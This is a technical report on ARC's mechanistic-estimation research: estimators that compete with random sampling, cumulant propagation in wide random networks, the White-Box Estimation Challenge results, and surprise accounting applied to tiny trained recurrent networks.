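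The paper therefore tries replacing the outer G with an ordinary average over a chosen distribution D of problems. An estimator is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim D}\big[(Y - G(Y \mid \Pi))\,X\big] = 0$$

This means that adding any multiple of X to the estimate would not reduce its average squared error. Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal numbers. The estimate 3c₂ has the right average, but it isn't accurate with respect to c₁, because adding 2c₁ would reduce its error.

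Linear regression can combine several estimates so that the result is accurate with respect to each of them, but the calculation may not be feasible. The paper tests this on the average product of n jointly normal variables with mean zero. For four variables, it equals

$$\sigma_{12}\sigma_{34} + \sigma_{13}\sigma_{24} + \sigma_{14}\sigma_{23}$$

with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. With 20 variables, there are about 655 million terms. Suppose two arguments each provide the sum of some of these terms. Adding the two sums would count any shared terms twice, so the right weights depend on how many terms they share. The authors prove that finding this number is #P-hard, even when each argument has a short description.

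The theorem applies only to weighted sums of the two estimates. The authors conjecture that no other efficient method can combine them accurately either. They do give an efficient method for combining estimates approximately when the arguments don't overlap too much, and leave the general case open.

Their second test uses the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but without the minus signs. Here regression does produce an accurate estimator, but it sometimes gives a negative estimate for a matrix with all positive entries, whose permanent must be positive. A more natural way of combining the same information avoids negative estimates but isn't accurate.

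Christiano and colleagues concluded in 2024 that defining good estimates by their average error over a distribution was unlikely to work. They left open whether any other formal version of the principle would match their intuitions about how an estimator should behave.

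## Estimates that compete with random sampling

ARC's attempts to define a good heuristic estimate were inconclusive, and since 2025 it has judged its estimates against random sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

### How accurate sampling is

To estimate a network's average output by sampling, a program draws N inputs from the input distribution, runs the network on each and averages the results. The expected squared error is

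$$\frac{\text{Var}}{N}$$

where Var is the variance of the network's output. The number of possible inputs doesn't appear in this formula. If a network is right on half of its inputs, 10,000 random runs typically give its accuracy to within half a percentage point, and any other accuracy is easier to estimate. This holds for the 64²⁰ sequences of 20 numbers just as it does for the 16.8 million sequences of four. Enumeration and many proofs get harder as inputs get longer, but sampling needs no more runs than before, and it requires no understanding of the network.

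Sampling is much worse at estimating rare events. If an event has probability p, the typical error after N runs is about 1/√(pN) times p, so a useful estimate takes many more than 1/p runs. In the example with three independent conditions, each is true one time in a million. The Alignment Research Center's figure of three million runs for estimating them separately is a bare minimum, because a million runs per condition would produce only about one hit for each. With 100 million runs per condition, the product of the three estimates would typically be within about 17 per cent of the truth, while direct sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ runs to match that.

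ARC wants to estimate the probabilities of rare events to use in adversarial training. One algorithm would search for an input distribution that makes catastrophic outputs more likely, while another would adjust the network to make them less likely. Both algorithms need an estimate of the rate of catastrophic outputs at every step, and if these outputs are rare, random sampling will nearly always give an estimate of zero.

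### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center first states its conjecture for a network M_θ that turns n bits into a number. For every architecture M, there should be an estimator 𝔾_M that works for all possible weights. For every setting of the weights θ, there should be an explanation π, with |π| ≤ O(|θ|), that lets the estimator meet three conditions. The first two are

$$\text{running time of } \mathbb{G}_M \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\text{Time}(M_\theta)\right)$$

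$$\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$$

and the third is that the estimator is mechanistic. Time(M_θ) is the time the network takes to process one input. 𝔼ₓ and Varₓ are the mean and variance of the output when all n-bit inputs are equally likely, and O(·) means "at most a constant multiple of". The tolerance ε determines how many samples the estimator has to compete with, which is 1/ε². If ε is 0.01, for instance, the estimator may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its squared error must be no larger than the average squared error from 10,000 random samples.

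This version fails because π can contain the answer. The average output is a single number, which fits within the size limit, and the estimator could copy it from π without using any structure in the network.

ARC's repair is to ask many questions about the same network. The input now has two parts, a context c and the remaining bits x. The explanation has to be ready before anyone draws c at random, and the estimator then has to estimate the average output over x for that particular context. The error condition becomes

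$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

where 𝔼_c is the average over random contexts. A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, so a model-sized π can't list all the answers. It could still list them for a context of 10 bits, which has only 1,024 values, so the repair only works when contexts far outnumber weights.

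The condition only has to hold on average over c, because a context could be a program that the network runs on x. An estimator that had to succeed on every context would have to predict the average output of any program, without help from π, because π doesn't depend on c.

If the principle required the estimator to verify π, ARC would allow the estimator |θ| times as long, because someone might have searched through a huge number of possible weights for a network whose average output is unusual by chance. π could contain the claim that this happened but not a short proof of it. ARC doubts that the extra time would be practical. The principle requires only that a suitable π exist, whereas the stronger version requires an algorithm that builds π during training.

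### Why structure should be enough

Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. ARC reasons that a gap too large to be a coincidence must have a cause, and considers two possibilities.

One possibility is that several gates share inputs, as in the three-input AND circuit, and the explanation only has to point this out. The other possibility is that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. There is then no further reason for the 49 per cent, so the explanation points out that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator tries all 1,024 combinations.

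The second case also shows why ARC's general claim is only that an estimator can match sampling. With time for just 512 runs, the estimator can try half of the combinations and guess 0.5 for the rest. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, a modest improvement on the 2.2 for 512 random samples. Large gains require structure that makes most of the runs unnecessary, and ARC expects trained networks to have plenty of it.

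*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* extends the conjecture to every estimation procedure, provided the mechanistic estimator has access to the training history of any weights involved. The idea is that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random. The paper calls this conjecture bold. If it is true, an algorithm could, for example, estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules of chess and the weaknesses of the networks' strategies.

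### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, mechanistic estimation means deducing the average output from the network's structure, whereas sampling means observing some outputs and assuming that the others are similar.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the difference with a network whose explanation suggests an average output of 0 and contains no other useful information. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs, and every output is 1. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should return

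$$\frac{100}{2^n}$$

because it has found 100 ones among 2ⁿ possible inputs and has no structural reason to think that the other inputs behave in the same way. For a network with 100-bit inputs, that is about 10⁻²⁸. If the network really does always output 1, ARC believes that some short explanation of this fact exists, but the estimator may not answer 1 until it receives that explanation.

A mechanistic estimator may therefore run the network, as in the case with 1,024 combinations, but it can't generalise from the results. As a rule of thumb, ARC counts an estimator as mechanistic if it uses no random or pseudorandom samples, though ARC says this is not entirely correct.

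The missing definition matters because the conjecture would be trivial without this third condition. Ordinary sampling meets the time limit and, on average over its random draws, the error limit too, with no explanation. Nobody can prove or refute the general principle until someone defines "mechanistic". ARC replies that its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide its research, which may be true when it judges its own algorithms.

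### Random half-spaces and random products

ARC began with problems that need no explanation because everything in them is random. In the first, an algorithm receives k random directions in n-dimensional space and must estimate how often a new random direction is within 90 degrees of all of them. The directions within 90 degrees of a given one fill half the space, so the algorithm is estimating the size of the overlap of k random half-spaces. This problem is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer ReLU network with random weights outputs only zeros.

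If there are two directions and the half-spaces are independent, the answer is ¼. If the two directions lean slightly towards each other, with a dot product of 0.1, the answer is about 0.266. With many directions, an accurate estimate has to include many small corrections like this.

ARC's algorithm builds a polynomial that approximates a function equal to 1 inside the overlap and 0 outside it. It starts with the constant 1, multiplies by the 0-or-1 function for the first half-space, and replaces the result with the closest polynomial of degree at most d. It repeats this for each of the other half-spaces, then calculates the final polynomial's average exactly. In n dimensions, d is the largest degree for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². For example, competing with a million samples in 1,000 dimensions means using polynomials of degree 2. Fitting these polynomials in the obvious way takes time proportional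 to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow, but writing them in the Hermite basis reduces this to roughly 1/ε².

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported in 2025, before publishing the details, that this algorithm competes with sampling in theory and in practice. The same approach works for other averages of products of random functions, if the functions are symmetric enough. It can estimate the share of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random list of clauses like those in a 3-SAT puzzle, and the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. ARC had no general solution for half-spaces whose directions are not all equally likely, or for half-spaces that a learning algorithm has adjusted.

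Random problems are also relevant to the irreducibility objection, because random weights are incompressible. ARC has sketched a way to extend this case to networks in general. If any structure in the weights makes a shorter description possible, π could be a description so short that it has no structure left. The estimator would check that π reproduces the weights, then treat π as if it were random. A network with no description shorter than itself would then be the easy case. But the plan needs a method that works for random instances of an architecture able to run any program, such as a recurrent network, which applies the same weights repeatedly. ARC didn't have such a method, and it isn't clear that anyone could find the short description during training.

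### Cumulant propagation through a random network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* studies MLPs with L hidden layers of n neurons each. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and each input consists of n independent standard normal numbers. The algorithm receives the weights of one network and estimates its average output over these inputs without running it. Most earlier theory of wide random networks fixes the input and averages over the possible weights, so it doesn't help distinguish one network from another.

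The method tracks cumulants, statistics that describe a distribution in increasing detail as their order rises. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of three values is the average product of their deviations from their means. For a normal distribution, all cumulants of order three or higher are zero, so these higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution of the network's values is from normal. The user chooses the highest order to track, K. With K = 2, the method is a form of covariance propagation.

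At the input, every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0. The first layer's weights then mix the inputs together. A third-order cumulant after this step is a weighted sum of those before it,

$$\kappa'_{ijk} = \sum_{a,b,c} W_{ia}\,W_{jb}\,W_{kc}\;\kappa_{abc}$$

and the other orders follow the same pattern. This step adds no error.

The error comes from the ReLU step. For each neuron, the method replaces ReLU with the polynomial that would fit best if the neuron's input were normal with the estimated mean and variance. A formula then gives each outgoing cumulant as a sum of products of incoming ones, and the method keeps only the largest terms. It repeats both steps for every layer, then returns its estimate of the mean output.

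For example, suppose two neurons have inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1. The formula's leading term multiplies the covariance by the probability that each neuron is active, which gives 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025. If the inputs are jointly normal, the true covariance of the outputs is 0.0258, so the error is small. But the same term estimates the variance of a single neuron's output as 0.25, when the true value is 0.34. As the network gets wider, the covariances between different neurons shrink roughly as 1/√n and the missing terms become negligible for them, but a neuron's variance doesn't shrink, so the error in its estimate remains.

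The method therefore calculates the variances separately, and does something similar for higher-order cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. If K is odd, it also tracks one extra number that summarises the next order. Without these two adjustments, the error stopped falling as the network got wider, and the method could no longer compete with sampling in wide networks.

These calculations use no explanation, but their tables of higher-order cumulants can be far larger than the network. The matching sampling principle limits the length of π and the running time but not the size of these tables. A "factorized" version of the method stores the highest-order table in compressed form, which reduces the running time by a factor of about n in wide networks without changing the estimate.

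### What the theorems guarantee

The paper's first theorem is that, for random networks with a fixed number of layers, the basic method achieves an average squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n²/ε²). This matches sampling, which needs about 1/ε² runs of the network at about n² steps each. The second theorem is that the factorized version takes only O(n/ε²) time if ε² is at most about 1/n², which makes it faster than sampling by a factor of about n.

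Both theorems concern networks whose width grows while their depth stays fixed, and both assume that ε shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. They guarantee accuracy only on average over the random weights, so the estimate for a particular network could be poor. The proofs cover polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, though the authors believe they could extend the proofs to most other activation functions.

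The experiments used ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths up to 256. To get the true averages, the researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256, the factorized methods beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations, but in the current code, operations that barely affect that number take up most of the running time.

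Cumulant propagation did especially well on rare events. In one test, the researchers used it to estimate the probability that a neuron's value exceeds 3, with about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random runs. Sampling with that many runs is less accurate than guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of under 30 per cent at probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, and it beat every alternative the researchers tried until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million. The researchers did not have to tell the algorithm about separate conditions like those in ARC's catastrophe detector example.

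Depth is the main weakness. The researchers conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K$$

where the constant depends on K, and their measurements roughly agree. With K = 3, doubling the number of layers multiplies the error by about eight, whereas the relative error of sampling doesn't depend on depth. So cumulant propagation wins at any fixed depth if the network is wide enough, and sampling wins at any fixed width if the network is deep enough. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more orders can even make the estimate worse.

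The researchers also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest this may be because the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random.

### The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, opened a public contest to improve on these methods. ARC said that its own methods "break down as the depth grows" and that it was very confident that others could improve them. It also strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

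Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of every neuron in the last layer. It may analyse the weights, run the network on sampled inputs, or do both. According to AIcrowd, the score is the mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget used, with a minimum multiplier so that inaccurate programs can't win by using very little computation. Lower scores are better.

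The warm-up round used networks with 8 layers, and Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). Phase 2 changed the networks' shape again (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Weights | 0.5 million | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
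| Budget (arithmetic operations) | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Prizes | None | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In each round, the budget is enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

Phase 2 accepts entries until 17 October 2026, so it has no final results yet. AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on private networks to decide the prizes when it opened Phase 2. The public scores may differ from the final ones, because a program can overfit to the public networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones.

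### Sampling led in Phase 1

AIcrowd reports that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling". *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of published entries, describes these methods. Scaling an input by a positive number scales the output of these networks by the same number, so entrants could average over the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Several teams replaced random directions with a fixed set of 66,048 evenly spread ones. Others used a quick calculation from the weights to find neurons that are almost always on or almost always off, and concentrated their samples on the rest.

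Team Puffi entered a sampling method and a mechanistic one. The sampling entry scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about seven times better than the 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ that another participant calculated for plain sampling. The mechanistic entry scored 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, more than twice as bad as plain sampling, although it was considerably more accurate at this depth than the third-order method it was based on. The sampling entry also analysed the weights, following cumulants through the first part of the network and using the result to correct its samples. This correction reduced the error by 17.6 per cent.

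Cumulant methods seem to have done so badly because of the networks' depth. According to the survey, one entrant found that the gain from the organisers' third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, and that the fourth-order version ran out of memory. The survey relied on a language model to digest the write-ups, and the published entries are not a representative sample. One entrant counted 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. The organisers also removed the two top-scoring entries, whose accuracy no published technique could explain. Even so, the survey's overall account agrees with AIcrowd's statement.

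### A wider, shallower network

For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64. If the conjectured error formula holds, this change alone should reduce the error of a third-order method by a factor of about 500.

The participant 504aldo has published a mechanistic entry that does roughly 200 times better than pure sampling at this shape, by 504aldo's own measurements. *Everything we tried* reports a score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ for the entry and about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for pure sampling. The entry was in tenth place on the public leaderboard on 10 September. It tracks third-order cumulants using about a quarter of the budget, while the paper's algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget to track them.

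Much of the entry's accuracy comes from a pattern that 504aldo noticed but can't explain. Part of the fourth-order cumulants is roughly proportional to the covariances, with a single constant for each layer. 504aldo fitted these constants on eight public networks. Earlier versions of the entry left out that part of the cumulants, and approximating it this way halved the score with almost no extra computation. Calculating it directly would have been slightly more accurate but would have taken too much computation. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote all of the code under 504aldo's direction.

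The entries above it are more accurate and use less compute, and 504aldo doesn't know how they work, so it is too early to say whether the winners of Phase 2 will have analysed weights or improved sampling. The $20,000 prize for the best algorithm may not show this either, because the judges say in ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that they are most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in those that rely heavily on sampling.

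Phase 1 shows that the mechanistic methods that entrants had published by August 2026 do worse than sampling on deep, fairly narrow random networks. It doesn't refute ARC's expectation about the best possible algorithm, because that algorithm might not exist yet. The Phase 2 entry is good evidence that deduction from the weights can beat sampling by a wide margin on networks with 16.8 million weights, but the organisers chose a network shape that favours deduction. Every network in the contest is untrained, so neither phase tests whether an explanation can capture the structure that training creates.

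## Counting surprise in tiny trained networks

A small squared error shows that an estimate is close to the truth, but it doesn't show whether the explanation behind the estimate accounts for everything the network does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a second way to score explanations, called surprise accounting, which tries to measure this by how surprising the network's behavior remains to someone who has the explanation.

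The unit of surprise is the bit. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so one coin landing heads carries one bit and ten heads in a row carry ten. An explanation's score is the sum of two numbers:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The surprise of the explanation counts the details it relies on that hold for no apparent reason. For example, if the explanation relies on a certain weight being positive, and the weight was equally likely to be negative, that adds one bit. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behavior still looks once the explanation is taken into account. The two surprises are added together, and a lower total is better.

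These two numbers correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound. Length and looseness have different units, so we can't tell whether a proof that is twice as long and half as loose is an improvement. The two numbers here can be added because both are measured in bits of surprise.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The same inputs feed two trees of the same shape, each with seven AND and OR gates. Some wires have NOT gates. A final gate combines the trees' outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 input combinations.

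| What the explanation points out | Bits it uses | Bits it leaves unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The above, and the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The above, and the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output could as easily have been FALSE, so each of the 256 TRUE outputs is worth one bit.

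An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Once we know that the final gate is an OR, each TRUE output carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415, bits of surprise. Specifying that the gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. This explanation does not prove that the output is TRUE, since an OR gate can still output FALSE.

The pattern of NOT gates appears when we compare each wire in one tree with the matching wire in the other. On the eight pairs of wires that come straight from the inputs, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate. On the seven later pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. Matching signals therefore start out as exact opposites. If the next two matching gates are of different kinds, one AND and one OR, their outputs are also opposites. If they are of the same kind, their outputs agree as often as they disagree.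 Nobody has yet noticed which gates match, so the best guess is that half of the pairs differ, and the correlation between matching signals halves at each layer, from −1 to −½, −¼ and finally −⅛. With that correlation, both inputs to the final OR are false with probability

$$\frac{1 - 0.125}{4} = 0.21875$$

instead of 0.25, and the circuit outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125. The observation costs 15 bits, one for each pair of wires, and saves about 15.08, so on its own it hardly pays for itself.

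It becomes valuable with the last observation: wherever one tree has an AND gate, the other has an OR. Stating this takes seven more bits, one for each pair of gates. Matching signals are therefore opposites throughout the trees, because NOT (a AND b) equals (NOT a) OR (NOT b). One tree computes the exact negation of the other, and anything OR its negation is always TRUE, so nothing is left to explain and this time the explanation is also a proof.

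A good explanation doesn't have to produce a proof. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the circuit's output as random.

### The standard for full understanding

Someone who had found only the first two patterns might have stopped at 107 bits, unaware that a much better explanation existed. ARC knows that 23 bits is about the limit because it built the circuit. It chose the gates of one tree at random, made a negated copy and joined the two with an OR. Making the copy fixed 7 gates and the presence or absence of 14 NOT gates. The final gate and the matching wires that lead into it add two more choices, for a total of 23. Unless another pattern arose by chance, the explanation includes every pattern that ARC built into the circuit.

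The Alignment Research Center (ARC) applies the same test to trained networks. It counts a mechanistic estimate as a full understanding if the estimate's total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. For instance, picking the best of 1,024 random candidates applies ten bits of optimisation. Training selects weights in a more complicated way, but it can't apply more bits of optimisation than the weights contain.

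This limit rules out brute force for most networks. At 32 bits each, the four-number transformer's 8,320 weights contain about 266,000 bits. Suppose an explanation checks all 16.8 million sequences and counts one bit of surprise for each correct answer. The total surprise is then about 63 times the number of bits in the weights. Training can't have produced that many separate coincidences with so few bits, so most of the correct answers must share causes that the explanation leaves out.

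The same reasoning applies to any explanation that uses more bits than the weights contain. But the test counts only surprising facts, so a step that follows logically from earlier ones adds nothing to the count, however much space it takes to write down.

The number of bits in the weights is only an upper limit on the amount of optimisation, which may be much smaller. A network with random weights has had no optimisation. A full explanation of such a network must leave almost nothing surprising about its behaviour, but it doesn't have to account for the particular weights. On ARC's standard, incompressible weights are a problem only if training selected them for something the explanation leaves out, whereas according to the irreducibility objection, nobody can explain an incompressible network.

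A lookup table can also meet the standard. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no answers. An explanation that checks them one at a time totals 1,000 bits. If the answers have nothing in common, training had to select for each of them separately, and no explanation can do better. In that case the Alignment Research Center considers the table "good enough". If a rule predicts many of the answers and the network uses it, an explanation that points out the rule will have a lower total, and the table will not meet the standard. Whether a table of learned facts counts as understanding is a separate, philosophical question.

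### Comparison with minimum description length

Statisticians have long used similar sums to choose between models of a dataset. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data using the model. The Bayesian information criterion, which ARC mentions, similarly adds a term for the model's complexity to a term for how well it fits the data.

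Unlike these methods, which choose a model, surprise accounting explains one that already exists. For the Boolean circuit, the data would be the 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE. Minimum description length would select a far simpler circuit, such as x₁ OR (NOT x₁). That circuit describes the data perfectly but doesn't explain why the original circuit, with its 15 gates and scattered NOTs, always outputs TRUE.

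Both approaches depend on what someone considers likely beforehand. The count of 23 bits assumes that each gate was as likely to be an AND as an OR. If nine in ten final gates were ORs, the fact that this one is an OR would add only 0.15 bits. ARC calls this kind of assumption a reference class. It wants to allow explanations that use different reference classes, combine several, or rely on a subjective one that doesn't correspond to a precise probability distribution. ARC concedes that the accounting is still partly informal and ambiguous. Two careful people could therefore get different totals for the same explanation, which matters most when the total is close to the limit.

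### Ten parameters

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released AlgZoo, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC thinks interpretability researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones.

ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Each has d hidden neurons and reads n numbers one at a time. After each number x_t, it updates the list of neuron values h by

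$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t\big)$$

and at the end it multiplies h by a third set of weights to get a score for each position. The highest score is its answer. This takes d² + d + nd weights. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers.

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it fully? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes, it believes |
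| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

The smallest network reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to point to the smaller. ARC begins by rescaling the two neurons, which doesn't change what the network computes. After the first number, the neurons hold A = ReLU(x₀) and B = ReLU(−x₀). After the second, they hold

$$A' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - pA + qB), \qquad B' = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + rA - sB)$$

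where p, q, r and s are the sizes of the four weights in W^{hh}. The network chooses x₁ as the smaller number if

$$\Delta = c_B B' - c_A A'$$

is positive, and x₀ if it is negative. Here c_A and c_B are positive numbers that come from the output weights.

If p, q, r and s were all exactly 1, A′ would be ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and B′ would be ReLU(x₀ − x₁). Only the neuron for the correct answer would be active, and the network would never make a mistake. ARC built this version by hand.

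In the trained network, p and s are at most 1, while q and r are at least 1. Suppose x₀ is positive, so that A = x₀ and B = 0. If x₁ is greater than r·x₀, only A′ is active, and the network correctly chooses x₀. If x₁ is less than p·x₀, only B′ is active, and it correctly chooses x₁. Between these two values both neurons are active, and

$$\Delta = (c_B r + c_A p)\,x_0 - (c_A + c_B)\,x_1$$

The network gets every input in this range right only if the two coefficients are equal, which requires r's excess over 1 to offset p's shortfall. In the trained network, the coefficients are equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹ (2,048). There are three more regions of the same kind when x₀ is negative.

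So the network is always right in four of its six regions and nearly always right in the two where both neurons are active. To estimate the error rate, picture each input as a point in a plane. The boundary between the network's two answers should be the diagonal x₀ = x₁. The small mismatch tilts each half of the boundary by about 1/4,096 of a radian, so the wrongly classified inputs fill two thin wedges with a combined angle of 1/2,048. Every direction is equally likely, so the error rate is

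$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

The calculated rate is very close to the one ARC measured by running the network. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten weights and whether each of the four weights in W^{hh} is larger or smaller than 1.
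- 4 bits for checking which coefficient is larger in each region with one active neuron.
- 22 bits for finding that the coefficients agree to within 1 part in 2¹¹ in both of the other regions.

The calculation is almost exact, so the surprise given the explanation is close to zero. The 4 bits may be unnecessary, because the comparisons follow from whether p, q, r and s are above or below 1, which the first 14 bits already cover. Dropping the 4 bits would reduce the total to about 36.

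At 32 bits each, the ten weights contain 320 bits, so the explanation is far below the upper limit. But the standard requires it to match the optimisation that training applied, which ARC has not measured. ARC argues that training probably had to tune the nearly equal coefficients, which makes 40 bits plausible, and is therefore "relatively comfortable" in claiming a full understanding. That claim seems reasonable, but even for a network with ten weights it depends on a judgement about the training process.

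ARC admits that this analysis is close to brute force, because it checks the regions one by one. ARC would not accept the same approach for a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights.

### Thirty-two parameters

The next network has four neurons and reads three numbers. ARC would not consider it adequate to check every region of a network this deep. The researchers looked for approximate symmetries in the weights, which let one calculation replace several. For example, if exchanging two neurons leaves the weights almost unchanged, a calculation for one region is also nearly right for its mirror image. Each symmetry reduces both the number of operations and the surprise of the explanation.

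The researchers made two estimates of the network's accuracy, which exploit different symmetries and use different amounts of computation. Both were roughly as efficient as sampling and lacked the large advantage of the ten-parameter estimate. Because an estimate for one network could be accurate by luck, the researchers added random noise to the weights and measured the average squared error over many noisy copies. An explanation fitted only to one accuracy figure would do badly on this test.

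ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it is about the smaller one. It also used the analysis to build a better version by hand, which is 99.99 per cent accurate.

### Four hundred and thirty-two parameters

The largest of the three networks has 16 neurons and takes ten numbers as input. Because checking every region was infeasible, ARC tried to work out what individual neurons represent, as interpretability researchers usually do.

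Neurons 2 and 4 form a small circuit that receives almost nothing from the other neurons. Its approximate rules are

$$n_2 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4), \qquad n_4 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(x - n_2 - n_4)$$

where x is the number the network has just read. Together they keep track of the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number arrived, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it.

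Neurons 6 and 7 use this information. Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number falls short of the maximum. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the second-latest number. If the network reads 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, the four neurons take roughly these values:

| After reading | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

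In the last row, neuron 7 shows that the maximum is 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. Neuron 6 shows that it would be only 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 without the second number. The second number must therefore be the largest, and 0.5 is the second-largest. Neuron 1 combines the other four to leave out the third most recent number instead.

ARC extended this idea to build a handmade network that calculates all ten of these leave-one-out maximums and reaches 99 per cent accuracy. But the handmade network needs 22 neurons, and the trained one has only 16. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one.

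Most of the 11 remaining neurons are also more densely connected, so ARC could not isolate them in the same way. Every rule above is approximate because the analysis ignores small weights. The resulting errors are larger for neurons that depend on several others, and ARC had no way to account for these errors.

ARC has a convincing description of five neurons but no adequate estimate of how often the network is right. It would consider an estimate that matched sampling "a major research breakthrough", and a full understanding would be even harder. Sampling takes very little compute. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications. 10,000 runs are enough to estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and they take fewer than 30 million multiplications.

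ARC has publicly challenged others to match sampling on the 432-parameter network. A good method should also work on noisy copies of that network and on five others ARC trained from different random seeds. ARC expects that a solution would have to combine feature analysis with the case-by-case approach that worked on the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to carry out most of the analysis.

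### Later attempts on the 432-parameter network

Readers of ARC's post soon began studying the network, and one found that four neurons, 1, 6, 7 and 8, closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far. The weights in the sum depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. This formula accounts for about 99 per cent of the variation in the neurons' values, though only about 95 per cent on some subsets of inputs. The reader found it mainly by observing the network as it ran, only partly explained how the network's weights produce it, and did not examine ten of the neurons.

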